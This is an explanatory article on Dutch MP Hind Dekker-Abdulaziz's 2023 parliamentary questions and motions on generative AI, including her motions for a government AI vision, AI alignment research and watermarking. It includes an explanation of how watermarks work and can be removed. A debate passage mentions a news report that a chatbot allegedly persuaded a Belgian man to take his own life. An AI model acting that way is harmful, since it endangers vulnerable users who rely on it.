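# Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz's 2023 parliamentary initiatives on generative AI and ChatGPT

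## Dutch AI policy and the tools of a member of parliament when ChatGPT appeared

Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz sat in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the directly elected lower chamber of the Dutch parliament, from January 2022 to December 2023. She represented D66, a social-liberal party that was then part of the governing coalition. In 2023 she used written questions, debates and motions to press the government for a policy on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code. In her best-known motion, which the House adopted on 4 April 2023, she asked for a single government vision on the use, potential and risks of the technology. The cabinet published one on 18 January 2024 and named her motion as the reason.

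Dekker-Abdulaziz had been in the House for ten months when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Dutch ministers already had an AI policy, and House members had argued for years about algorithms in government. Both focused far more on systems that classify, predict or help make decisions than on systems that generate text.

### A seat on the Digital Affairs committee

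Dekker-Abdulaziz took the oath on 25 January 2022. The House had spread the installation of new members over two weeks because of quarantines, and she was installed in the second, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Beëdiging van mevrouw Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66)*. Most of her work on AI went through the standing committee for Digital Affairs. The trade publication Computable reported that the House set up this committee in April 2021 because members had been discussing technology in fragments and losing sight of risks, opportunities and values that cut across subjects. It had 34 members and 30 substitutes. The committee chose her as its deputy chair in the 2022–2023 session, as the Speaker announced in the Tweede Kamer's *Regeling van werkzaamheden*.

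Her membership ended on 6 December 2023, when a newly elected House took its seats. The Tweede Kamer's *Afscheid van de Kamer in oude samenstelling* records that, at a farewell the day before, the Speaker called her "the digital conscience of the House" and credited her with the first motion written by AI. Some eighty departing members received a tribute that afternoon, so the praise is probably inflated, but her colleagues clearly knew her for digital affairs.

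The committee was large, but only four members attended its debate on AI on 25 January 2023, which the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) records word for word. Dekker-Abdulaziz chaired the debate and had to hand over the chair for a few minutes to speak for D66. Danai van Weerdenburg, of the right-wing opposition party PVV, remarked bitterly that the plenary hall was getting all the attention while a debate about the future took place in a back room.

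Two members of the cabinet answered parliament's questions about AI. Alexandra van Huffelen, a member of D66 like Dekker-Abdulaziz, was State Secretary (a junior minister) for Kingdom Relations and Digitalisation. She handled algorithms in government and the negotiations on an AI treaty in the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation. Micky Adriaansens, of the liberal party VVD, was Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate and handled investment, innovation and the position of business. It was not always clear to members of parliament which of the two to ask. When Dekker-Abdulaziz asked whether the treaty was an opportunity to hold American platforms responsible for their content, Adriaansens first answered about a different European law and then passed the question to Van Huffelen.

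Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD, who often co-signed motions with Dekker-Abdulaziz, had requested the January debate. She recalled doing so in September 2022 or even that spring. On the morning of the debate, a newspaper published an opinion article under her name and a colleague's that ChatGPT had written in full. In the debate, Rajkowski spoke at length about care robots, medicine and firms that were afraid to share data. She wanted ethical rules at European level so that the Netherlands would not burden its companies with rules of its own. Dekker-Abdulaziz pressed Adriaansens on whether a member state could protect human rights better than the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI, which was still under negotiation. Adriaansens favoured a level playing field. Members of the committee worked together despite such differences. Barbara Kathmann, its longest-serving member, told two new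 ministers in a later Tweede Kamer debate that the committee worked differently from what people in The Hague were used to, and that its members were constructive whether they belonged to the coalition or the opposition.

### What a motion can and cannot do

The simplest tool is the written question. A member sends questions to the responsible minister, who must answer in writing but does not have to promise much, and the Tweede Kamer publishes both the questions and the answers. In answers about ChatGPT and education published in the 2022–2023 session, the cabinet promised to follow such systems closely and to consider what else was needed if existing rules fell short.

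A committee debate allows follow-up questions. Members speak in turn (five minutes each on 25 January), the ministers answer, and members can interrupt. Members cannot table motions, but they can get promises from ministers. For instance, Kauthar Bouchallikh of the green party GroenLinks got Van Huffelen to promise a yearly check on whether the new supervisor of algorithms was coping.

A member who wants the House to take a position on an issue asks for a two-minute debate, a short plenary debate held mainly so that members can table motions. Van Weerdenburg requested one at the end of the January debate. Rajkowski was less keen, as she preferred to hear any specific complaints the PVV had in the room and perhaps settle them there.

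A motion is a short text in a fixed form that starts with "The House, having heard the deliberations", sets out considerations and ends with a request to the government. *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* (Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga, 2023) cites in its considerations the government's own advisers, who had found existing AI policy inadequate. If the minister then leaves a motion "to the judgement of the House" (*oordeel Kamer*), the government does not object to its adoption. The minister can also advise against a motion, but the House can still adopt it. This happens often enough that the cabinet has a routine for it, and a Tweede Kamer agenda from 2026 lists a December 2025 letter with a plan of action for motions the House had adopted against ministers' advice.

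An adopted motion carries political weight, but it does not legally bind a minister and cannot change a statute or the budget. The exception in practice is a motion of no confidence, after which the minister resigns by constitutional convention. If a minister ignores any other motion, the sanction is another debate. Collard (2023), in *D66 toont haar antidemocratische tendensen*, described a case from the end of 2022. The House adopted a motion by Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party against carrying out the European digital identity, but the cabinet went along with the European plan anyway. Leijten then managed, with difficulty, to get Van Huffelen to account for this in a debate. Dekker-Abdulaziz took part, and Pieter Omtzigt, an independent member, lectured her on the basics of democracy. Collard's article is an attack on D66, and its account reflects that, but the order of events fairly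 illustrates how little a majority can achieve through a motion when a minister is unwilling to act.

Even willing ministers can be slow to carry out a motion. In early 2021 the House adopted a motion against the use of nationality, ethnicity and place of birth in government risk models. Two years later Van Huffelen was still collecting lists of those models. Five ministries had finished, and the rest were due to follow by the end of March. Such a motion needs work from every department, and members can dispute for years whether the government has carried it out. It is much easier to carry out a motion that asks for a document, as Dekker-Abdulaziz's request for a vision did, because one or two ministers can write it and anyone can see whether it has arrived.

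### The action plan, the scientific council and a slow reply

The cabinet had made its first joint AI plan, the Strategic Action Plan for AI, in October 2019. Its aims were to use the social and economic opportunities of AI and to safeguard public interests. That year, companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies founded the Netherlands AI Coalition, which had about 500 participants by early 2023. The government later funded AI through the National Growth Fund, a public investment fund. Adriaansens told the committee that the government was putting €230 million into AI knowledge, innovation and talent, and that a further programme for AI in schools had received €80 million.

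In June 2018, the cabinet asked the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent advisory body, for advice on AI and public values. The council delivered its report of some 500 pages, *Opgave AI* ("Mission AI"), in November 2021. In the covering letter, WRR (2021) wrote that AI is best compared with the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer, which it calls "system technologies". These spread through the whole economy and serve many purposes, so nobody can determine the extent of their effects in advance. A government therefore cannot deal with AI through a single law or ministry. *Artificial Intelligence*, WRR's English summary of its position, warns that without proper preparation, society could end up stuck with a technology that does not serve its interests.

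From the history of the earlier system technologies the council derived five tasks for government:

- demystification, or replacing unrealistic images of AI with knowledge;
- contextualisation, or creating surroundings in which AI can work well;
- engagement, or involving groups in society;
- regulation that will last;
- positioning, or thinking about the country's place in the world.

Each task came with recommendations, ten in all. According to the Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI'*, the council's recommendations on demystification were that the government make learning about AI an explicit goal of its own work and set up algorithm registers as a first step towards wider public understanding. WRR's *Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie* closed with a recommendation to build a policy infrastructure, "to begin with an AI coordination centre".

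When the report arrived, the cabinet had resigned and long coalition talks were still under way. Blok (2021), in *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, therefore left the substantive reply to his successors and thought it might come before the summer of 2022. It came on 7 October 2022, eleven months after the report.

In that letter, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the cabinet accepted that AI was a system technology and therefore needed an approach across all ministries. It went through the five tasks and found that it was already working on each. For regulation it looked mainly to the EU and the AI Act. It also announced new steps, including a compulsory algorithm register for public bodies, a single framework of safeguards for their use of algorithms, and €2 million a year until 2026 for digital skills. The letter, which came less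 than eight weeks before ChatGPT, gives a good idea of what ministers meant by "AI" that autumn. Its examples were image recognition in cancer diagnosis, a tool to estimate the risk of readmission to intensive care, drones that inspect wind turbines, speech software for people with poor sight, and self-driving vehicles.

In the January debate, Van Weerdenburg called the letter window dressing and an evasive manoeuvre. It ran to eighteen pages and was signed by six ministers, but answered almost every recommendation with a phrase like "we are working on it". She had expected a plan with dates. She also suspected that the money for skills was an existing budget for people who cannot use a computer, relabelled as AI funding. Adriaansens replied that nobody can use AI without knowing how a computer works, which did not really address that suspicion. The minister partly conceded the larger complaint,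 saying that the council's study and the government's own plans had run side by side and that nobody may have connected them well enough.

Dekker-Abdulaziz was milder, as one would expect from a coalition member whose party colleague was being questioned. She told Van Weerdenburg that she partly shared the frustration, but that the cabinet had just launched a register and a supervisor: "We're not there yet, but we're somewhere." In her own speech she complimented the government and then asked whether it was doing enough. She clearly knew the council's report well. She finished with a string of slogans, "from image to understanding, from technology to application" and so on, that began with the council's headings for its first two tasks.

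### Why algorithms were a sore subject

The background to the register and the supervisor was the childcare benefits scandal. For years the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud and demanded large repayments, which ruined many of them. A risk model that helped officials choose whom to check had used nationality as one of its factors. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Van Huffelen had dealt with the aftermath in her previous post at the finance ministry, and she told the committee that everyone knew what could go wrong with data about citizens.

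The algorithm register is a public website on which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. It went online in December 2022, and participation was voluntary. The register held 109 entries by 15 February 2023, when the committee debated algorithms in government, according to a VVD member whose remarks are recorded in the second of the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) reports. Bouchallikh had counted fewer than thirty entries from central government, although the national audit office knew of at least 86 algorithms, and some of the riskiest, used to detect fraud, were missing. Van Huffelen had already explained that registration could not become a legal duty before 2024 because the definitions had to match the AI Act.

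Dekker-Abdulaziz called the low turnout disappointing and asked what Van Huffelen could do to raise it before registration became compulsory. She preferred a compulsory list of central government's algorithms that would be useful to the people who have to deal with them, rather than a register of everything, which would contain too much data for anyone to survey. She also called the government a greedy collector of data and cited the audit office's finding that the police collected more data than their calculations required.

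The supervisor was a new unit within the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) that started work in January 2023. Its main job was to coordinate the many inspectorates that deal with algorithms in their own fields, such as finance or the media. Asked whether the authority had enough capacity, Van Huffelen first read out an answer from ChatGPT, which she found "fantastic" and entirely empty. She then said that funding would rise from €1 million in 2023 to €3.6 million in 2024.

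Several members doubted that this amounted to supervision. Stephan van Baarle of the party DENK called the unit a supervisor that does not supervise, and Evert Jan Slootweg, a Christian Democrat from the coalition, thought "expertise centre" might be a better name. Dekker-Abdulaziz welcomed the unit but shared the worry. She asked whether it would deliberate or enforce, whether it would wait for complaints or act beforehand, and whether it could impose fines. The arrangement has lasted, and the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, lists the "algorithm authority" at the data protection authority in the portfolio of the state secretary who took over digital affairs in February 2026.

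Van Huffelen told the committee in January 2023 that ChatGPT was not the algorithm that worried her most. She understood that teachers were alarmed about essays, but she said people had at least some idea of how the chatbot worked, whereas nobody could see why a social media platform led one user and not another into a bubble of hatred. Dekker-Abdulaziz had begun her speech that afternoon with ChatGPT. She said that AI had been a large and elusive subject for many people, that ChatGPT was quickly changing this, and that politicians now had to make choices.

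## From questions about ChatGPT to the motion for a government vision, January to April 2023

### Twelve questions and a late answer

On 18 January 2023, Dekker-Abdulaziz and her party colleague Paul van Meenen put twelve written questions to five members of the cabinet. Two days earlier, a newspaper column and a report by the public broadcaster NOS had described how pupils used ChatGPT for their homework. *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Van Meenen* (Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Meenen, 2023) begins with five questions about schools: what ministers thought of the reports, what guidance teachers had, and how to protect the quality of education. Two more questions deal with business and three with the labour market. In question 11, they asked whether the 2019 Strategic Action Plan for AI could still cope with recent developments, and whether the cabinet was willing to revise its approach.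 Finally, they asked for answers before the committee debate on AI on 25 January.

The answers came on 13 March, nearly seven weeks after that debate. Van Huffelen and Adriaansens, who also wrote on behalf of three colleagues, said they had tried to answer on time but failed. The House published their replies with the questions, again as *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Van Meenen* (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Van Meenen and colleagues, 2023).

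The cabinet shared the members' concerns about schools, where bias in AI could put groups of pupils at an unfair disadvantage and students could use ChatGPT to cheat on written assignments. It also saw dangers outside the classroom. Users could still get prejudiced or discriminatory answers despite the built-in safeguards, and the technology made it easier to produce disinformation and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The cabinet saw higher productivity and help with writing and programming as benefits.

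The cabinet left most of the response to schools, which had to work out how AI fitted their own idea of good education. They could draw on webinars and articles from two support organisations, Kennisnet and SURF, and on a help desk for digital literacy due to open in 2023. The ministers noted that calculators and computers had also had large effects and were now common in class. They expected critical reading to become more important, because ChatGPT could produce an explanatory text very quickly but could not derive meaning or context from it.

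The answers on business were optimistic. On average 13% of Dutch companies used AI, against 8% in Europe, and the cabinet wanted at least 75% of small and medium-sized firms to use advanced digital technology by 2030. With large-scale adoption, AI could bring economic growth of 1.4% of GDP a year. That figure came from a 2020 report by the consultancy McKinsey, so it is of little use for judging the "most recent developments" that the question was about.

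The members had asked how the cabinet had mapped the impact of AI on jobs. The cabinet listed studies by other bodies, such as the OECD and the Dutch research organisation TNO, several of which were about workplace surveillance or health and safety rather than how many jobs might be lost. It gave no estimate of its own. When the members asked for more depth on the opportunities and threats, the reply opened with a quotation from ChatGPT. According to the quotation, ChatGPT's effect on the Dutch labour market was unknown because the model was new, but it could cut costs in areas such as customer service, automate some tasks and raise demand for people who can work with it. Unlike in the January debate, the ministers did not comment on the chatbot's answer. They added a similar answer of their own, saying that some jobs may disappear, others may appear, and workers will need new skills. They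 were more specific about platform work, where algorithms match workers with customers and set rates, and about discrimination by recruitment software.

The cabinet's answer to question 11 was the least satisfactory. It wrote that the 2019 plan had "laid the basis" and that three recent papers described its current efforts: the Digital Economy Strategy, the Work Agenda for digitalisation and the response to the WRR report. All three had appeared in October and November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so they could hardly count as a response to it. A committee of senior officials would monitor developments and adjust where necessary, but the cabinet did not say whether it was willing to revise its approach.

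### What she asked on 25 January, and what ministers replied

Dekker-Abdulaziz had already raised many of the same issues in person before these answers arrived. In the Tweede Kamer committee debate of 25 January, she called AI a great opportunity but also a threat to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. She compared it to a growing wave and said the country could surf on it if it was ready in time, but would otherwise go under. She said AI could benefit science and the development of medicines, create jobs and reduce dependence on countries such as China. On that last point, Adriaansens answered that Europe had to invest together and hold AI systems from outside the EU to European rules.

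As an example of harm, Dekker-Abdulaziz cited a student called Robin, who she said had been unable to take an online exam during the pandemic because the camera did not recognise her due to her skin colour. She asked whether Van Huffelen shared her worry that AI carries offline inequality into the online world. Van Huffelen said she did, and called it one of the main reasons for regulating AI. She added that the supervisor did not have to wait for the AI Act, since privacy law and the ban on discrimination already applied.

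The student was Robin Pocornie of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, who had taken her complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination cases. In December 2022 the institute had found enough grounds to suspect discrimination, so the university had to prove otherwise. In October 2023 the institute ruled that the university had not discriminated against Pocornie by using the exam software, but had done so by handling her complaint carelessly. The example was therefore weaker evidence about the software than it seemed in January, though it does show how hard it is for a student to prove that software discriminates.

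Dekker-Abdulaziz also asked about photos and data that AI systems use without permission. Adriaansens took this as a question about privacy and explained that anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, with or without AI. Dekker-Abdulaziz clarified that she meant copyright. She said that ChatGPT draws on texts from the internet, some of them copyrighted, and that it does something with them, although it does not copy them literally. She asked how the government would uphold copyright in that case.

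"That simply applies, so it's not allowed," Adriaansens replied. She thought the rules were clear but hard to apply, because people might not be able to see what had happened or know where to report it. The rules were less clear than the minister suggested. Dutch copyright law has an exception, based on a 2019 EU directive, that permits automated copying for data analysis unless the rights holder has reserved that use, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers the training of chatbots.

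Dekker-Abdulaziz's question about insurers followed from the exchange about stricter national protection of human rights. Adriaansens had called human rights a noble aim. Dekker-Abdulaziz answered that they were of vital importance and asked what the country would do if a private company released an AI system for insurance that excluded people. Adriaansens said the national supervisor could step in and could raise the case in the AI Board, a planned body of European supervisors. She added that they would have to see whether this worked.

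In her second turn, Dekker-Abdulaziz moved from companies to the state. The draft AI Act required a human rights assessment for high-risk systems, but it also contained exemptions for law enforcement and border control. She asked whether those exemptions covered the assessment, since governments above all should protect human rights. Van Huffelen said that the police and border authorities would have to carry out the assessment too. Three weeks later, Barbara Kathmann of the Labour Party told the same committee that the AI Act would exclude those two areas from the assessment. Van Huffelen's reassurance was therefore less firm than it sounded, though the accounts may have differed because the text was still under negotiation.

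Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Huffelen also disagreed about the openness of the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Dekker-Abdulaziz said the process had started out open but the drafting sessions were now closed. Van Huffelen denied "with force" that it lacked transparency. She said a small group of states prepared the texts, but civil society organisations took part in the plenary meetings where the texts were discussed and the decisions were made. She promised the House a timetable of the negotiations.

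In the first round, Dekker-Abdulaziz asked whether Van Huffelen saw the importance of "an up-to-date overarching AI strategy", a coordinated approach by the cabinet. Neither minister answered directly. Adriaansens came closest when she referred Van Weerdenburg to the 2019 plan and later papers, as the cabinet would do again in March. Dekker-Abdulaziz did not raise the question again in her second turn, which she used to discuss the AI Act, the treaty and an expertise centre, an idea she would return to later in the year.

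### Schools, public algorithms and AI safety

Her first AI motion of the year was about education. On 1 February, in a debate on digital learning materials, she and Van Meenen asked the cabinet to develop an AI strategy for education "in the short term" and to keep the House informed of its progress. *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Van Meenen* (Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Meenen, 2023), no. 45 in its file, argues that a strategy would limit the harm AI does to education and increase the benefit, and that education has to keep meeting the needs of society and the future labour market. In March the cabinet wrote that it would set out its view on AI in education in its response to two advisory reports. This went some way towards the request but was not a strategy.

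In the Tweede Kamer committee debate on algorithms in government on 15 February, Dekker-Abdulaziz called algorithms a double-edged sword. She said they save officials time and make government more efficient, but carry risks when officials use them wrongly, and that everyone in the room knew examples of this. She said it was up to politicians to set the conditions and arrange supervision. She did not mention ChatGPT in her speech and was referring to systems that assess people or help decide about them.

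She was also more involved in this subject than most members, because she and Renske Leijten were the committee's rapporteurs on the clean-up of risk models that used nationality or ethnicity. Van Huffelen wanted the government's own audit service to check the results. Leijten objected that this service also advised ministries on how to set up such systems. She offered to come up with an alternative with Dekker-Abdulaziz, and Van Huffelen accepted the offer at once.

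When State Secretary Van Huffelen promised to urge her colleagues to fill the algorithm register, Dekker-Abdulaziz asked if there was a deadline. Van Huffelen named the end of the year for central government. Dekker-Abdulaziz also said experts had told her that the AI Act did not treat social media recommendation algorithms as high-risk. Van Huffelen replied that another European law, the Digital Services Act, covered their supervision.

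In her next motion, *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (Dekker-Abdulaziz, 2023), no. 986 of 28 March, she asked the government to look into how it could encourage new scientific research on AI safety, for example at an organisation like NWO, the Dutch research council. The motion uses the English term "AI alignment", which it explains as bringing AI applications into line with "our norms and values". It says the WRR had already warned of the need for this, that AI applications can best develop according to this principle, and that this requires new research.

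Rajkowski had already raised the idea of alignment in the January debate. Speaking for the Party for the Animals as well as her own VVD, she had proposed "value alignment AI" as a possible solution, so that advanced AI would always act on values that people consider important. She said that how to build this in was an important question, and that developers should not be able to put such technology on the market without ethical guidance beforehand. Adriaansens thanked her for the innovative suggestion and promised to bring it to the European negotiations.

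Rajkowski had market rules in mind, whereas Dekker-Abdulaziz asked for research. She asked the government only to consider how to encourage such work, and her motion mentions no amount or date. NWO was a sensible example, as it was already putting €25 million into ROBUST, a long-term programme on trustworthy and explainable AI to which the economics ministry added €7.5 million. Even so, it was unusual in early 2023 for a member of parliament to use the vocabulary of AI safety researchers in a motion. She tabled the motion separately from that day's two-minute debate on AI, and it was not among the three motions from the debate that the House voted on a week later.

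### The vision motion

Three members spoke in that two-minute debate on 28 March. The record in the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* shows that the mood had changed since January, when Rajkowski had talked mostly about opportunities. This time she opened with chatbots that had told users "I want to be human" and with that morning's newspaper story about a Belgian who had taken his own life, allegedly after a chatbot persuaded him to. Van Weerdenburg objected that such outputs depend on what the user types, and that members should not pretend AI could already think for itself. Rajkowski agreed that the input could explain the outputs, but thought they should fit Dutch norms and values regardless.

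Dekker-Abdulaziz spoke last. She said that the big technology companies seemed to be racing to release the best AI application, and that the Netherlands was not prepared for AI's influence on society. Schools would have to adapt because of the risk of cheating, she said, and companies could start replacing more human thinking with a chatbot. She added that AI could also help the economy by simplifying and speeding up work. She called the 2019 action plan "far out of date" and unfit for the current situation. Fifteen days earlier, the cabinet had answered her question about that plan by pointing to existing papers. She now wanted a general vision of how government and society could deal with applications such as generative AI.

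The motion, originally no. 998, is short. Its final version is *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski* (Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski, 2023).

The first consideration, and the reason for acting now, is that the development of AI-driven hardware and software, "such as generative AI", has sped up. The second is that companies are already marketing applications that can be very valuable in government work, and the third is that using AI also brings risks, "certainly within the government". Her speech was mainly about schools, jobs and the economy, but the considerations specifically mention the government's use of AI, which is consistent with her work on public algorithms in February.

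The fourth consideration is that the House had already adopted a motion asking the government for a strategy on education, almost certainly the one she had tabled with Van Meenen on 1 February. From this she concludes in the fifth clause that AI affects more than education. Her argument is that if schools need a strategy, so do the other areas AI affects.

The House therefore asks the government for an "integrated vision" on the use, the potential *and* the risks of new AI products, naming generative AI as one example. "Integrated" (*integraal*) means that the vision has to cover the subject as a whole instead of ministry by ministry. The Dutch text puts an accent on the word "and" before "risks" to stress that the vision must cover them too.

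The motion sets no deadline and does not ask for money, legislation or a new organisation. It also does not mention the 2019 plan, which Dekker-Abdulaziz had just dismissed in her speech, so the cabinet could carry out the motion without withdrawing or rewriting anything. These omissions made the motion easy to accept, but they also gave ministers a great deal of freedom over what to write and when.

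Adriaansens accepted the motion within minutes. She said a vision on generative AI seemed "a very good idea" and that she would work on it with Van Huffelen. She mentioned research into new technologies under the Work Agenda, said she would discuss the form more widely in the cabinet, and gladly left the motion to the judgement of the House. Her summary narrowed the request, since the motion asks about new AI products in general. Nobody objected, and the cabinet's eventual paper covered only generative AI.

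Rajkowski had tabled a companion motion, no. 997. In it, she expressed concern that regulation was lagging behind while more and more people used AI, and that the AI Act and new European product liability rules could still take some time. She asked the cabinet to list the negative consequences and excesses that AI could bring for Dutch society, and to talk to organisations about how they were taking responsibility for reducing the risks ahead of the AI Act. The cabinet had to report to the House by the summer of 2023. Adriaansens shared the concerns and left this motion to the judgement of the House as well.

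Before the vote on 4 April, the two members signed each other's motions. The texts stayed the same, but under the rules of the House a motion with a changed list of signatories is an amended motion and gets a new number. No. 998 became no. 1003, with Dekker-Abdulaziz's name first, and no. 997 became no. 1002, titled *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz, 2023). The two largest coalition parties were now jointly asking for both a list of harms and a broader vision.

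They did not need each other's votes. Members of the House normally vote by party group, and the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023) lists every group in favour of both motions except Groep Van Haga, a small right-wing splinter group. Supporters ranged from the Socialist Party and GroenLinks to the PVV and the far-right Forum for Democracy. Such a majority is impressive, but it was easy to win because neither motion required anyone to choose between innovation and stricter rules. The cabinet now had until the summer to report on the harms, but no deadline for writing the vision.

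## Disinformation, watermarks and a call for an expert team, June to October 2023

While the House waited for the list of harms and the vision it had requested in April, Dekker-Abdulaziz took up the narrower problem of chatbots that invent statements and attribute them to real newspapers. She raised it in a committee debate on disinformation that began on 14 June 2023, ran out of time and continued on the morning of 6 July. That evening she tabled a motion on watermarks for AI content. In October she returned to the idea of a central group of experts, six months after her party had voted against a similar PVV proposal.

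### Invented quotations and the question of who judges them

In the Tweede Kamer debate of 14 June, Dekker-Abdulaziz said that 72% of people got their daily news from social media. She argued that if AI meant nobody could trust images and voices any more, there might be far more false information. She stressed that news outside social media was still reliable, but said that generative AI also quoted regular newspapers "without it being true", which she called dangerous for trust and unlawful. She wanted a watermark on AI content, or at least a notice in big, fat red letters.

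Van Weerdenburg shared the worry but thought Twitter already had a good remedy. Its Community Notes let users add a correction to a post, and the note appears once users of different political leanings have rated it helpful. She had recently seen a fake photo of smoke above the Pentagon with a note directly below it explaining that AI had made the image, so the fright had lasted "a millisecond". Slootweg said the same photo had briefly wiped $500 billion off American share prices. If his figure is roughly right, the note came too late for some people. Dekker-Abdulaziz replied that notes helped, but that it would be much better to oblige OpenAI and similar companies to state when AI had generated something, so that users would not have to find out for themselves.

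Generative AI was a minor subject in these debates, and members spent far more time on anonymous accounts, recommendation algorithms and Elon Musk's management of Twitter. Dekker-Abdulaziz spent much of her time on a plan for traceable accounts, in which users could hide their names from each other but could not easily return after a platform had banned them. Van Huffelen rejected the plan because platforms would have to record their users' identities. In the Tweede Kamer session on the morning of 6 July, Dekker-Abdulaziz spent only a few sentences on AI, saying she was mainly thinking of incorrect quotations from news media and was preparing a motion with Rajkowski.

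The sharpest disagreement was about who decides what counts as disinformation. Wybren van Haga, whose group had been the only one to oppose the vision motion, accused the cabinet of acting as a "Ministry of truth". He said the government had itself spread falsehoods about the coronavirus and the benefits scandal, and that only criminal law should limit speech. Dekker-Abdulaziz interrupted to help him, as she put it, and said that articles 131, 132 and 137d of the Criminal Code already defined disinformation.

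The three articles cover incitement to crime or violence against the authorities, the spreading of such incitement, and incitement to hatred, discrimination or violence against groups of people. Most false statements break none of them, though some can, and a true statement can break them too. Dekker-Abdulaziz had been more careful a month earlier in *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister en de Staatssecretaris* (Dekker-Abdulaziz, 2023), where she asked how the authorities applied the three articles to people who spread disinformation. Van Haga answered that somebody would still have to decide whether a statement was true, and that the state should be very reluctant to do so.

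Van Weerdenburg said politicians on the left liked the idea of a ministry of truth until they imagined a minister from her side of politics in charge of it. Freek Jansen of Forum for Democracy objected to the European code of practice on disinformation, in which platforms promise to work with fact-checkers. He thought it turned journalists, who ought to criticise the state, into censors of citizens. He also thought it was worse for a platform to hide a post than to delete it, because the post's author would still believe he was free to criticise. Kathmann pointed out that the Dutch state could not delete anything from Twitter. Rajkowski agreed with Van Haga that the government should not determine what is true, but said he seemed quite willing to determine it himself.

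Van Huffelen answered that the government does not decide what disinformation is. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, companies must remove illegal content once they know about it. They must also assess and limit the risks their services create for public debate, but they decide what to do with harmful but legal content. Her ministry could report posts to some platforms through a special channel, and the platforms were free to ignore the reports. It had used the channel to report a post that advised voters to fill in two boxes on the ballot paper, which makes a vote invalid. On 6 July Van Weerdenburg asked Van Huffelen to confirm that "Brussels" did not decide what disinformation was either, and she did.

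By then Dekker-Abdulaziz was defining disinformation differently, as the deliberate spreading of incorrect information to harm society, which excluded spreading nonsense by accident. Van Weerdenburg complained that she was mixing up criminal offences with conspiracy theories, which are usually legal. The definition also fits chatbots poorly. A chatbot can invent a newspaper quotation without anyone intending harm, so the quotation is an error until someone knowingly spreads it. A watermark would at least avoid the argument about truth, since it shows where a text or image comes from and leaves people to judge the content.

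### The watermark motion

In motion no. 185, *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski* (Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski, 2023), the two members say there is no guarantee that generative AI spreads fully correct information and names its sources correctly, which can give people wrong ideas about what news media have published. They therefore call on the government to ask the European presidency to put mandatory watermarks on the agenda of the AI Act negotiations. Spain had taken over the presidency five days earlier. The watermarks would apply to AI-generated texts and images that use copyrighted sources.

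A watermark is a signal in the content itself. It can be visible, like a logo across a photo, or hidden so that only software can find it. To hide one in an image, a program changes the colours of many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a detector recognises. An image can have millions of pixels, so the program can repeat the pattern many times, and the detector can often still find it after someone crops or compresses the file.

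Text has much less room for a hidden signal. One method adds the signal as the language model chooses each word. A secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, differently for each word, and the program makes the model more likely to choose from one half. A detector that has the key then counts how many words come from the favoured halves. Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100, give or take 7, so a count of 140 is almost certainly due to a watermark. In 20 words the same proportion is 14, which ordinary text reaches by chance about one time in seventeen.

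Short invented quotations, which worried Dekker-Abdulaziz, are therefore about the hardest text to watermark. The method also works badly where only one wording is correct, as in an address or a line of law. Users can remove the watermark by paraphrasing or translating the text, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch it off.

The motion also differs from a general labelling duty, which requires someone to tell the public that AI made the content, for example in a line below a photo, whatever sources the AI used. Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski asked for a particular technique, and only for content that draws on copyrighted sources. They did not explain how to recognise such content. If the motion covers everything from a model that learned from copyrighted texts, it covers almost everything ChatGPT writes. If it covers only answers that use a particular article,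 someone has to trace that article, and a language model does not normally record which articles it used.

The Tweede Kamer's *Desinformatie en onlineplatformen* (2023) records that Van Huffelen advised against the motion in the evening debate. She understood the request, but said that it was not technically possible for the time being, although researchers could look into it. This surprised Dekker-Abdulaziz, who had read a letter from the justice ministry on deepfakes as support for watermarks. Van Huffelen replied that the draft AI Act already required a marking on AI-generated content, but that marking was different from watermarking. She added that a watermark was "not always watertight", since people could photograph the image again, and that copyright was a separate subject, for which she could not say that watermarks were the solution.

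Dekker-Abdulaziz replied that Van Huffelen did not have to supply the technology. She only wanted the cabinet to push the negotiations in this direction, and would leave it to the engineers to say eventually if it could not be done. This fairly answered the technical objection, because the motion only asks for a place on the agenda, but she did not respond to the stronger point about copyright. Van Huffelen promised to work hard to make generated content recognisable but did not change her advice.

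The House adopted the motion the same day. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Desinformatie en onlineplatformen* (2023) lists fifteen groups in favour, with 108 of the 150 seats between them, from the Socialist Party to the VVD and the orthodox Protestant SGP. The PVV, Forum for Democracy, JA21 and Groep Van Haga voted against, as did the Christian Democrats, who were in the coalition. A majority also went against Van Huffelen's advice and backed a motion by Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz in favour of a European ban on disruptive recommendation algorithms.

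### What the AI Act requires

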